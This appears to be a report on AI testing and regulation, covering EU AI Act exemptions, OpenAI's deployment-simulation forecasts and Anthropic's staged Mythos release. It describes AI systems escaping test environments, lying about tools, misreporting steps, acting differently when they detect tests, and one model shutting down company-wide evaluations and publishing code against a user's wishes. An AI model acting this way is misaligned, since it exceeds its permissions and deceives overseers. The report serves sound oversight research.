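Whether these were tests also matters in law. Article 2(8) of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, exempts research, testing and development on an AI system or model before a company places it on the market or puts it into service. Companies must still obey other EU law while they test, and "[t]esting in real world conditions shall not be covered by that exclusion" (*EU AI Act*, 2024, from AGORA, a public archive of AI laws). Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital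 Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that lawmakers amended much of the Act in July 2026 but did not change this paragraph.

Three definitions, which the European Commission's *Article 3* sets out, decide how far the exemption goes:

- *Placing on the market* means first making a system or a general-purpose model available in the EU in the course of business, whether or not anyone pays for it.
- *Putting into service* means supplying an AI system for first use in the EU for its intended purpose, either to a customer or for the company's own use.
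- *Testing in real-world conditions* means temporary testing of an AI system for its intended purpose "outside a laboratory or otherwise simulated environment". Its aim must be to gather reliable data and to check that the system conforms to the Act.

Lawmakers thus made the laboratory a legal boundary without defining "laboratory". They seem to have had planned field trials in mind. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 60* reproduces the rules for such trials outside official test programmes. These rules cover "high-risk" systems, such as tools for sorting job applicants, and require a written testing plan. The Act also calls participants "subjects" and defines their informed consent. Unlike a company's trial of a hiring tool on real applicants, a hacking exercise with a faulty network connection does not easily fit this description.

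### The argument that the incidents are exempt

A lawyer for Anthropic could begin with the text of Article 2(8). The company was testing models for dangerous abilities, which companies do before release because they do not yet know what a model can do. If the model was not yet on the market or in service, the exemption covers the test, and Article 2(8) does not require the test to go well.

The exception for real-world testing does not obviously help a regulator. Such testing must be of the system for its intended purpose, and breaking into strangers' computers is not Claude's intended purpose. It must also aim to gather data under real conditions to check conformity, but Anthropic meant to run a simulation and believed it was running one. On this reading, a laboratory test that accidentally reaches real companies still counts as a laboratory test.

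The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model and its overall design both support the same reading. The definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, describes the Act to Soares as "product legislation", built around when something enters the market. He says there is no clear consensus on how the Commission's powers apply to models still in testing.

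Even if the incidents were exempt from the Act, they would still be subject to other EU law, which Article 2(8) keeps in force during testing. The Act separately preserves the rules on personal data, which could well matter if the database rows that Opus 4.7 reached described people in Europe.

### The argument that the Act applies

Whether the EU's research exemption covers a test that reaches real companies may depend on why the law exempts laboratory work. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, a memorandum for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, looks for guidance in the EU's chemicals regulation. That regulation has lighter rules for scientific research that uses small quantities "under controlled conditions", which official guidance explains as having measures to minimise or control people's exposure to the substance. Pistillo suggests that lighter rules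 are justified because accidents under such conditions do less damage. If containment is the reason for the exemption, a test without containment has a weak claim to it. A court might also say that a real company's servers are plainly outside any "simulated environment".

A regulator's lawyer might reasonably decline to rest a case on this argument alone. Pistillo uses the comparison with chemicals to interpret a different exemption, in Article 2(6), for models that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research. The purpose of a rule also does not remove the words "intended purpose" from a definition.

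Apollo Research's reading of internal deployment offers a second route. Pistillo argues that Article 2(8) covers only the period before *any* deployment, inside the company or outside it. The argument has three steps:

1. "Putting into service" includes supplying an AI system for the company's own use in the EU. A staff version of a chatbot or a coding agent could therefore count.
2. The Act speaks of putting *systems* into service, and of placing general-purpose *models* on the market. But Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, treats a model as placed on the market once its developer builds it into a system that is on the market or in service.
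3. A model generally needs tools, permissions and an interface before staff can do much with it, so internal deployment usually involves building it into a system. The Act then applies to both the model and the system.

On this view, a company could lose the exemption months before it has its first customer. OpenAI's later scheme similarly treats internal deployment as a separate stage. The narrow exemption in Article 2(6) would rarely cover a general-purpose model, because staff use it for many things besides science. Recital 25 of the preamble, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, also supports this view, because it exempts product-oriented research only until the system or model is put into service or placed on the market.

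Pistillo calls the matter an open question. A capability test is not itself internal deployment, so for the July incidents, Apollo's reading helps a regulator only if the regulator can show that staff in the EU were already using the same model for ordinary work when the test went wrong. If nobody was using the model yet, the reading supports the exemption. Anthropic has dated the earliest incidents to April but has not published a date for each run, so outsiders cannot tell from its account which was the case.

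A third argument concerns the company's duties rather than the test itself. I think it is a better argument for a regulator than the first two, and it is the closest to the Commission's own position.

The Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, including loss of control. The Commission told Soares that these duties run "across the entire lifecycle of the model", from the start of its main training run until its retirement. A company that places a model on the EU market is therefore accountable for how it managed these risks during development, and running a hacking test with an unchecked internet connection is poor risk management.

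This argument avoids the dispute over what counts as a real-world test, but it depends on the model reaching the market. It could work for Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 if Anthropic has made them available in the EU. It does not obviously work for the research model, which may never be released to customers. The law would then be hardest to apply to the research model, which is the newest and the one outsiders know least about.

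The exemption probably covers the act of testing an unreleased model, even when the test goes wrong. It is much less likely to excuse the developer of a model already on the market from assessing the danger of its tests.

### Where the Commission's inquiries stand

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, has had enforcement powers since August 2, 2026. A regulation that took effect on August 10 sets out how the Commission evaluates models and runs proceedings that may end in a fine, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026).

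The Commission has so far responded by requesting information. On October 9 its technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. One topic was whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic received such requests about the summer's incidents, after the AI Office found the documents they had volunteered insufficient. Lawyers objected that the research exemption puts testing beyond the Commission's authority.

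No formal investigation had opened by December 6. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a December 4 Bloomberg report that proceedings against both companies could begin in December or slip to January. A spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies. The Commission also wanted to know whether the breaches had affected any organisation based in the EU. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, which is the lifecycle argument in brief. A fine could reach 3% of a company's annual sales.

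The Commission has already applied the Act's reporting duty to an accident in testing. Soares writes that it acknowledged OpenAI had failed to file a required report after a separate incident in May, when models left their test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software.

The AI Office can also have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a company can reply that it has shut the model down and now uses a different one. A recall suits a product that stays the same long enough for a regulator to act, but these models often change sooner than that.

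### Internal use in California and New York

Unlike the AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act explicitly mention internal use. SB 53 became law in September 2025 and the RAISE Act in December. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compares the two state laws as they stood in January 2026 and finds their provisions on internal use nearly identical.

Both laws define deployment as making a model available to a third party, so developers don't have to publish a report on a new model until it has outside users. But both also require large developers to explain how they assess catastrophic risks from their own use of a model, including the risk that it evades human oversight. Developers must review those assessments before they deploy a model or use it "extensively" inside the company, and send the state a confidential summary every three months. Neither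 law defines "extensively", which could refer to the number of staff, the hours of use or how much the company relies on the results.

The differences lie mostly in how the state finds out about a problem:

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|
| Must large developers register with the state? | No | Yes, with renewal every two years |
| Normal deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
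| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes, for staff who handle the risk of such incidents | None |

If Anthropic's incidents qualified and the clock started when it identified them on July 24, New York's 72-hour deadline would have fallen on July 27, the day Anthropic notified the affected organisations and three days before it told the public. California's deadline would have fallen in August. Neither deadline would have shortened the months that passed before anyone looked at the transcripts. A capability test also may not count as internal "use", since the model is doing no work for the company.

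### Three gaps in the rules

Kwon and Casper argue that laws on advanced AI are designed like product regulation, which assumes that development comes before deployment. They identify three resulting gaps.

The word "extensively" and the EU's research exemption both leave room for argument over whether the rules cover internal use. A proposed federal law, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, is worse because it defines deployment as release outside the developer's custody. Its ban on deploying models that break its rules could therefore never apply to a model that stays in the developer's custody.

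Kwon and Casper imagine a company that assesses a system in January, then trains it further and connects it to new tools every day in February. By March the system may be able to do much more, yet the company can treat each change as too small to report. The EU's Code of Practice, which explains how developers can comply with the AI Act, calls for a new assessment when a model's abilities change materially, but the developer judges what is material. Kwon and Casper expect this problem to be worse for systems used only inside the company, because customers press developers to keep released versions stable. That pressure seems weaker for chatbots, whose makers often update them under the same name.

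Regulators lack information about internal systems, which don't attract the complaints, journalists and outside researchers that products on sale do. A regulator may have the power to demand documents, but it has to know which company to ask and what to ask for. New York's register helps identify companies but doesn't show which internal systems they run. Quarterly summaries partly show this, but the state doesn't get the underlying test data it would need to check them.

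The July disclosure shows the third gap most clearly. Anthropic found the incidents through its own review, and a company that had not reviewed its transcripts would have had nothing to report. Kwon and Casper contrast this with medicine, where a drug company must submit its trial protocols to the American regulator before testing begins. Under a similar rule, someone outside Anthropic could have asked in advance how the company knew that the machines were offline.

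## Replaying real conversations to test an unreleased model

Deployment simulation, a method that OpenAI published in June 2026, gives an unreleased model real requests from users, but the answers never reach those users. This is roughly the reverse of Anthropic's hacking exercises, which gave models an invented task on a network that turned out to be real. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tested whether a company can use the method to forecast how often a new model will misbehave in public.

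Ordinary safety tests are poor at estimating how often a model gives unsafe answers in public use. Testers often write the prompts by hand or collect ones that made earlier models fail, so a score measures how well a model handles hard cases but not how often such cases come up. For instance, GPT-5.1 gave unsafe answers to 15.9% of OpenAI's difficult prompts about hate and 6.6% of those about sexual content. In public use, however, disallowed sexual content was more common than hateful content, appearing in 53 of every 100,000 replies compared with 38.

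### From an old conversation to a forecast

Call the model already in public use Y and the candidate for release X. The procedure has five steps:

1. Researchers take a random sample of users' messages from recent conversations with Y. They keep each conversation up to and including the sampled message and delete the rest.
2. X writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches X's replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has recorded before.
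4. The researchers write grading instructions for each kind of misbehaviour, and another model applies them to all the replies. The researchers then freeze the instructions and the resulting forecast.
5. If the company releases X, the researchers apply the same instructions to X's real conversations and compare the two results.

For any one kind of misbehaviour, the forecast rate r(X→Y) is the share of X's replies that show it when X continues conversations taken from Y. The realised rate r(X) is the share of X's replies that show it once the public is using X. The method treats the first as an estimate of the second:

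r(X→Y) ≈ r(X)

This works if people bring X much the same conversations they brought Y, and if X behaves in the replay as it does in the finished product. The replay also covers only one reply from X. Y wrote the earlier replies, and the replay doesn't show how the user would have answered X. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments, but this did not noticeably improve the estimates.

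The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with identifying details removed. The conversations covered the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. These four releases allow three forecasts, because GPT-5 has no predecessor in the data. The sample includes only users who let OpenAI use their conversations to improve its models. It excludes business customers, employees, conversations with attached files and "temporary" chats, so it may under-represent people with something sensitive to ask.

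The researchers tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Some concern content OpenAI disallows, such as extremist propaganda, and others concern conduct, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. The researchers compared the replay's forecasts with those from two simpler methods. One used OpenAI's existing sets of difficult prompts, and the other assumed that each category's rate would stay the same as for the previous model.

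### Direction and size

The simplest forecast is whether a behaviour will become more or less common. The difficult prompts cover nine of the 20 categories. In those nine, there were 13 changes in rate by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The replay got the direction right for 12 of them, and the difficult prompts for seven. Across all 27 changes in those categories, the replay was right 20 times and the difficult prompts 16 times.

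Extremist content accounts for much of the gap on large changes. No model produced it in response to the difficult prompts, so the forecast from these prompts was always no change, which counts as a miss. Excluding extremism, the replay was right nine times out of ten and the difficult prompts seven times out of ten. But the misses show a real weakness in the difficult prompts, because extremist content in public use rose from 0.8 to 4.6 per 100,000 replies between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 while the test score stayed at zero.

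The replay also estimates the rates themselves. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the typical forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. If the true rate was 10 per 100,000, a forecast with that error would be 15 or about 6.7. Forecast and realised rates correlated strongly on a logarithmic scale (r = 0.91). But some of these behaviours are hundreds of times more common than others, so a forecast can correlate well just by separating the common from the rare, which the previous release's rates can often do too.

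### The comparison with last time's rates

Before seeing how GPT-5.4 behaved in public, the researchers registered the hypothesis that the replay would predict its behavior better than the previous rates would. The final analysis did not support this. The replay came closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66, where support conventionally requires a value below 0.05).

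Four categories show why the average came out this way. The figures are cases per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Confirmation hacking (asking needless questions instead of doing the task) | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

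The replay forecast the rate of lying about tools very accurately, while assuming the previous rate would have missed a threefold increase. The replay also forecast that GPT-5.4 would fabricate facts half as often as GPT-5.2, but GPT-5.4 fabricated them more often. The two results nearly cancel out in the average because the scoring rule gives common behaviours the most weight.

The replay's least accurate forecast was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while presenting the step as a search. The replay predicted that the rate would fall steeply, but it tripled, reaching 21 times the forecast.

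Williams and colleagues defend the method by noting that it did better where rates changed. It was more accurate than reusing the previous model's rates in eight of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the other nine. However, before release a company has only the forecast and does not know which categories will change. For GPT-5.4, the replay predicted that rates in eight categories would differ from GPT-5.2's actual rates by a factor of at least 1.5. Five moved in the predicted direction and three moved the other way. A company could reasonably treat such a forecast as a reason to investigate, but it would be a weak basis for approving a release.

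The timing matters too. The researchers registered their first forecasts on March 6, 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out. After the release they made the replay more realistic and registered new forecasts on April 20, one day before they first looked at the outcomes. So the forecasts in the main analysis were blind, but OpenAI did not have them when it decided to release the model. The researchers then found two mistakes in the figures for the simpler methods, both of which had made the replay look better than it was. The evidence changed at each stage:

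| | Replay against last time's rates | Replay against difficult prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts made before release | p = 0.64 | p = 0.13 |
| Revised forecasts, outcomes still unseen | p = 0.20 | p = 0.006 |
| After correcting the mistakes | p = 0.66 | p = 0.047 |

Williams and colleagues made the corrections after seeing the outcomes, so they do not call the last figure confirmation. The forecasts made before release supported neither hypothesis.

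The search for new kinds of misbehaviour went better. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the automated audit would have found it before that release. This is encouraging, but the researchers ran the audit after the release, and calculator hacking is only one, fairly common behaviour. For GPT-5.4 they found nothing new in about 700,000 real conversations. Assuming their audit catches anything that appears at least ten times in the sample, they infer that no new kind of misalignment occurred more than about three times in 100,000.

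### Where the error comes from

A forecast can fail because the replay differs from the real product, or because people's conversations have changed. Williams and colleagues separated the two by also replaying GPT-5.4 on its own conversations, which gives the rate r(X→X). The total error is then a product of two ratios:

r(X→Y) / r(X) = [r(X→X) / r(X)] × [r(X→Y) / r(X→X)]

The first bracket compares results for the same model on conversations from the same source, so apart from chance any difference comes from the replay environment. The second keeps the model and the environment the same and changes only the conversations. The errors can also cancel. If the replay environment halves a rate and the older conversations double it, the forecast will be right by luck.

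Flaws in the test environment caused most of the largest errors. Without them, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main cause was that the test ran the model on different software from what ChatGPT's users get, and they have since fixed this.

This is encouraging for the method, because a company can repair its own software but cannot stop its users from changing. It can also look for such faults before release by replaying the old model on that model's own conversations and comparing the results with known rates. It can measure the effect of changed conversations only once the new model is in use. That effect was small between successive versions of one product a few months apart, but Williams and colleagues warn against assuming that it would stay small if a new model had very different abilities or tools.

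Misbehaviour also varies while a model is in public use. When the researchers tracked it week by week, this variation was typically larger than the change from one model to the next, although the very largest changes came with new models. OpenAI had also revised the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation, while a model was in use. So r(X) is an average over a particular period, which in this study was the second and third weeks after release. The researchers now think it would be better to replay only the most recent conversations.

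### Can the model tell?

A replay also addresses evaluation awareness, which Williams and colleagues measured with GPT-5.2 in three ways. They showed a separate copy of the model a complete record and asked whether it came from real use or a test. They searched the model's written reasoning for statements that its alignment was being tested. They also searched it for "metagaming", which OpenAI defined in March 2026 as reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the story of the task, such as whether a hidden grader will notice a shortcut.

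| | Real use | Replay | Tests for scheming | Tests for reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judged to be a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 99.99% | 100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 26.8% | 1.2% |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 61.9% | 76.0% |

(Reward hacking means getting a good score by a trick instead of doing the task.)

Realistic inputs lower these figures because most tests are easy to recognize. In explanations of its verdicts, the copy of GPT-5.2 mostly cited obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. Messages from real users rarely contain these. In the real conversations that it misclassified as tests, users were often trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

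However, the copy judged each record separately, so the similar rates do not rule out that a model could tell a replay from real use. The experiment also replayed GPT-5.2 on its own conversations. In a real forecast, the earlier replies come from an older model, and the new model might notice that it would not have written them.

It is also unclear how much a model's awareness of being tested distorts results, and in which direction. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) studied long tasks in which an agent meets a warning, restriction or obstacle and has to decide what to do. All six models did worse in the safety tests than in comparable real situations, the opposite of what researchers usually fear, and the gap was largest for models that often misjudged what a test was for. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant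 difference, but telling it the test's correct purpose raised its success rate substantially, and telling it a false purpose lowered it.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a more familiar result from a small experiment on Anthropic models. When peralice added a sentence telling the model that the task belonged to a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the earlier Fable 5.1's barely changed (57% to 53%). The experiment took a couple of days and used a single task designed to tempt the model, and peralice calls the work very tentative. The result may agree with Hsu and Arnesen's, because the added sentence hinted at what the test measured.

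A count of how often a model recognises tests does not show whether its scores are too high or too low. Anthropic reported that in 43% of its audit transcripts, Claude Mythos 5.2's internal activity showed it treating the situation as a test and letting that shape a real choice. The figure for Claude Opus 5.5 was 36%. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the blogger cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed. For cheema, the important property is "evaluation invariance", the extent to which a model acts the same whether or not it thinks it is in a test. Replaying real conversations gives a model less reason to think it is in a test, though it does not make the model more invariant.

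### Replaying work that uses tools

Replaying a chat is fairly easy because everything the model needs is in the text. A coding agent, however, may use tools hundreds of times in one session to read files, run programs or contact other computers, and its next step depends on what those tools return. Re-creating all of those files and services as they were is often impossible. Running an untested model on the live ones could cause the harm the test is meant to predict.

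Williams and colleagues used another model, GPT-5.4, to simulate the tools. To make its responses realistic, they gave it the record of the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only access to network services. They used this method on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI staff had used the coding agent Codex.

They then showed a GPT-5.4 judge pairs of sessions, one real and one simulated, and asked which was real. The judge picked the simulated session 11.6% of the time without the extra material and 49.5% of the time with all of it, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Another model, or a patient engineer, might still have spotted differences that GPT-5.4 missed.

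Replaying GPT-5.4 on its own sessions gave rates of misbehaviour that matched the real ones roughly within the margin of error. The researchers then used the same sessions to forecast how GPT-5.5 would behave, and it came out worse than GPT-5.4 in most categories. The match for GPT-5.4 is good evidence that the simulated tools were realistic, but it does not show that the forecast for GPT-5.5 was accurate.

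### A version for outsiders

Only OpenAI has ChatGPT's private conversations, so nobody outside the company can repeat the main study. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tried a public substitute called WildChat, a collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to older OpenAI models in return for letting researchers publish what they wrote.

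Replaying about 100,000 of these public conversations gave rougher forecasts. In Williams and colleagues' comparison, the average error was a factor of 2.44, against 1.75 with OpenAI's own recent data. Forecasts from the public data were right about which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, while guessing would be right in half. Sheahan and Carroll call the predictions surprisingly accurate, and they are, given the age of the data. But 95% of them fell within a factor of about 11 of the true rate, which is a wide margin for a release decision.

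The public data was least accurate for agents. Six of the categories, including fabricated facts and lying about tools, seemed most closely connected to tool use, and their errors were about 37 times as large as those in the other categories. This is unsurprising because about two thirds of the sampled WildChat conversations contain at most two user messages, and 3% consist of a single greeting.

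Outsiders also usually cannot read a model's full reasoning, and without it a grader has more trouble telling a lie from a mistake. Hiding the reasoning from the grader raised the average error for misaligned conduct from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. The error grew much more for concealed uncertainty, where a model presents a guess as a fact.

Public data makes it possible to compare companies. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies and asked GPT-5.4 to flag any misaligned reply. For the 11 models that also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for provoking serious misbehaviour in invented scenarios, the two rankings were almost identical. Sheahan and Carroll do not know whether this is because everyday failures predict serious ones or because Petri's overall scores largely reflect everyday failures such as careless errors. If the second explanation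 is right, the agreement is only weak evidence about serious danger.

### A laboratory test made from earlier use

In December 2026 OpenAI sorted its ways of measuring alignment into three groups: fixed tests for known risks, methods for understanding behaviour during training and deployment, and adversarial auditing, in which testers try to provoke failures. It discussed external validity and evaluation awareness under the first group. It put deployment simulation in the second, along with monitoring how its own staff use its models.

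Each group has gaps that the others can partly fill. Fixed tests miss failures that nobody thought to test for. Monitoring catches a failure only after it has happened. Adversarial auditing can uncover rare, serious failures but does not show how often they would occur. A replay estimates frequency, but OpenAI does not expect its experiments to measure behaviour rarer than once in 200,000 messages. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a replay of one million would have about a 10% chance of including at least one case.

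Replaying conversations is still mostly a laboratory test. Researchers can compare two models directly on the same conversations, and no user receives the replies. But the inputs come from people who used an earlier model, not from the researchers, and those people were exposed to that model's mistakes. Conversations with each released model are then used to test the next one.

A company that turns failures found in real use into tests, and then keeps adjusting its models until they pass, may end up with models that are good at those tests and no better elsewhere. In March 2026 OpenAI said it had become significantly more cautious about this risk, though it still thought tests based on real use were worth running. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, from November 2026, describes a six-week outside check in which the research group's staff will work at OpenAI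 and examine how well the company's internal tests capture behaviour such as deception.

When a model does something new, there are no earlier conversations of that kind to replay. In 2026, OpenAI had to withdraw a long-running model from its staff. The model failed partly because it kept working for so long, so replaying shorter sessions with older models would probably not have revealed the problem.

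## Claude Mythos Preview and release in stages

If a model is too new for replaying old conversations to be informative, its developer can release it to a few people at a time and watch what happens. Anthropic did this in 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, which could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Because this ability would be as useful to attackers as to defenders, Anthropic at first offered the model only to organisations that maintain important software.

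OpenAI had tried something similar in 2019 with GPT-2, a model that writes text. It released the smallest of four versions in February, larger ones in May and August, and the largest in November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. But anyone could download each version, so OpenAI was increasing the model's size in stages rather than the number of users, and it could not take a version back. The blogger thezvi also points out in *Claude Mythos* that OpenAI acted out of general caution about an unfamiliar technology, while Anthropic had a specific danger in mind.

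### From staff to the public

| From (2026) | Who had access | What they used |
|---|---|---|
| February 24 | Anthropic's staff and some outside pilot users | Early versions of Mythos Preview |
| April 7 | About 50 partner organisations | Mythos Preview |
| June 2 | About 150 more organisations, once they met security requirements | Mythos Preview |
| June 9 | The public | Claude Fable 5, a new model with added safeguards |
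| June 9 | The partners | Claude Mythos 5, the same new model with some safeguards lifted |
| June 12 | Nobody | Anthropic suspended both new models |
| July 1 | The public | Fable 5 with a stricter safeguard |

Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues note in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that Mythos Preview was available inside Anthropic for at least six weeks before its announcement. For the first time, Anthropic held a model back from wide staff use for a 24-hour review. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview describes about a dozen quick checks, including a replay of a week of coding requests from staff. The reviewers found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals and recommended going ahead.

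The most worrying behaviour appeared only afterwards, when staff used the model under monitoring. When a researcher asked an early version to end one evaluation, it shut down all similar evaluations across the company, despite warnings to be careful. In another case, an early version published internal code against the user's wishes. Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents. It thinks the review missed such behaviour partly because very long sessions are hard to simulate, and partly because the worst actions are too rare to appear in a small sample.

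Anthropic then adjusted the training, using what staff had learned to improve the model. Nearly all the incidents, including the most severe, involved early versions that the partners never received. What staff learned therefore applied most directly to those versions, and Anthropic had less time to observe the improved one.

By June, participants in the partner stage, called Project Glasswing, had found more than 10,000 serious security flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The slow part was now checking, reporting and repairing the flaws. A sealed test could hardly have shown this, because the delay depends on how quickly people can fix software. But Anthropic had chosen the partners because they defend software, and its terms restricted them to cybersecurity, so their good conduct was poor evidence of how other people would use the same model.

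A few people in a private online chat group reportedly gained unauthorized access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) relays Bloomberg's account that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor and that the group guessed the model's location from leaked information about the company's past practices. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a vendor's environment, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic probes unauthorized access to its advanced Mythos AI model* (2026). The group reportedly did not use the model for cyberattacks, but it still had access about two weeks later.

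David Lindner, a security executive whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, considered a leak almost inevitable because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. For example, if each of 3,000 people has a one in 1,000 chance of letting an outsider in, the chance that at least one does is about 95%. But here the outsiders reportedly got in through a vendor, so a shorter list of partners might not have kept them out.

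Fable 5 brought in users whom nobody had selected. The public stage could therefore test the safeguards against people with a reason to defeat them, which the partner stage could not. When Fable 5's classifiers detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that this happens in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

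But Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are two configurations of a new model, so Fable 5 was not the April model with safeguards added. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair rates the new model modestly above Mythos Preview at cyber tasks and slightly behind it on alignment. What Anthropic learned from its partners was relevant to the new model, but the company had to argue that the lessons carried over.

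### Too many changes at once

Between April and June, Anthropic changed the users, the model, the safeguards and the permitted uses, so a comparison of the two stages could not separate the effects of these changes. For example, if a company records more harmful incidents after opening a model to the public, the new users could be less careful or more hostile, the new model could behave worse, or the company could be monitoring more conversations.

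The product also changed within a stage. Two days after launching Fable 5, Anthropic revised its description of a safeguard against using the model to develop competing AI systems, because the safeguard had changed. During the June suspension, the company trained another classifier, which blocked one reported way around the safeguards in over 99% of cases but also flagged harmless coding requests more often. Fable 5 could therefore have been more restrictive in July than in June, even though the underlying model was the same.

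A staged release is still useful because a company can learn from a single case that a failure is possible. But it needs a comparison group to learn how much difference the model makes, or whether a new safeguard caused an improvement.

### Turning the queue into a control group

A company can get that comparison by randomizing the order of access. Those still waiting for the model serve as the control group for those who already have it. The comparison lasts only until the last group gets access, so it provides little evidence about effects that take years to appear.

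Anthropic could have done this with the 150 organisations it added in June by admitting a random half at once and the rest in August, then comparing how many serious flaws each half repaired over the summer. But early partners would have repaired software that the later half also used, which would have made the model look less helpful than it was. The partners could also switch to Mythos 5 a week after the expansion, so the result might have been an average over two models.

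A lottery also raises an ethical problem, because it might delay help to a water company with urgent security problems. It is easier to justify when the AI developer cannot serve everyone anyway. Anthropic expected such a shortage with Fable 5, and planned to include the model in subscriptions for two weeks and then remove it until there was enough computing capacity. A lottery among subscribers would have rationed the same capacity and also produced a control group.

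The order in which people get access can be informative even if nobody randomised it, as long as the researchers can account for how it was decided. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studied 5,172 customer-support agents at a large American software company, most of whom worked in the Philippines. The company was introducing an assistant, built on OpenAI's GPT-3, that suggested replies during live chats. Agents could ignore the suggestions. During the study, 1,636 agents received access, mainly in autumn 2020 and the following winter.

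Agents first had to attend a three-hour training session, and only two people could teach it. Managers chose who attended and split members of the same team into different sessions so that customers would not have to wait. Within the average team, the share of agents with access rose from 5% in October to 70% in January, so two colleagues doing the same job in the same office might start months apart.

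A simple comparison would still have misled the researchers. Agents with the assistant resolved 2.5 customer problems an hour, and agents who never got it resolved 1.7. But the first group had already been resolving 2.0 before they had the assistant, so they were stronger to begin with. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore compared changes:

effect = change among agents who received the assistant − change over the same period among agents without it

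After also adjusting for differences between agents and for their growing experience, they found that the assistant increased the number of problems resolved per hour by 0.30, or 15%. Less skilled and less experienced agents improved the most, by about 30%. The most skilled and experienced agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly.

This method assumes that, without the assistant, both groups would have changed by the same amount. The assumption fails if managers picked people who were about to improve anyway. To check, Brynjolfsson and colleagues used the date when the first member of an agent's team got access to predict when that agent would get it. This gave a larger estimated gain of 0.55 problems an hour. So there is no sign that favouring strong agents inflated the 15% estimate, but the size of the estimated effect depends on the method.

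The company had earlier run a small trial with about 50 agents, half of them chosen at random to receive the assistant. The results were similar, but the researchers did not know who had been in the control group. They had to compare the treated agents with everyone else who lacked access, so they lost much of the benefit of randomisation.

The assistant may also have changed during the rollout, so agents who started later may have used a different version. The effects were similar whatever the starting date, which is reassuring for this product over these months but is much weaker evidence about today's far more capable models. The study also covers only one firm and could not measure effects on wages or on how many people the firm hired.

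Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, later gave an AI assistant to randomly chosen support agents. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports that these agents finished chats faster and that the time savings were mainly among weaker performers, as in the earlier study. Customers also gave agents with the assistant higher ratings, whereas Brynjolfsson and colleagues had found no meaningful change in customer satisfaction.

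### Society as a laboratory

A staged release can be an experiment in another sense. In 1994 the sociologists Wolfgang Krohn and Johannes Weyer argued that modern societies often discover a technology's risks only by using it. Laboratory work on a reactor, for example, cannot show how an industry of reactors will perform over decades with ordinary staff. Society then becomes the laboratory, and the public bears risks that would otherwise fall on researchers and their volunteers.

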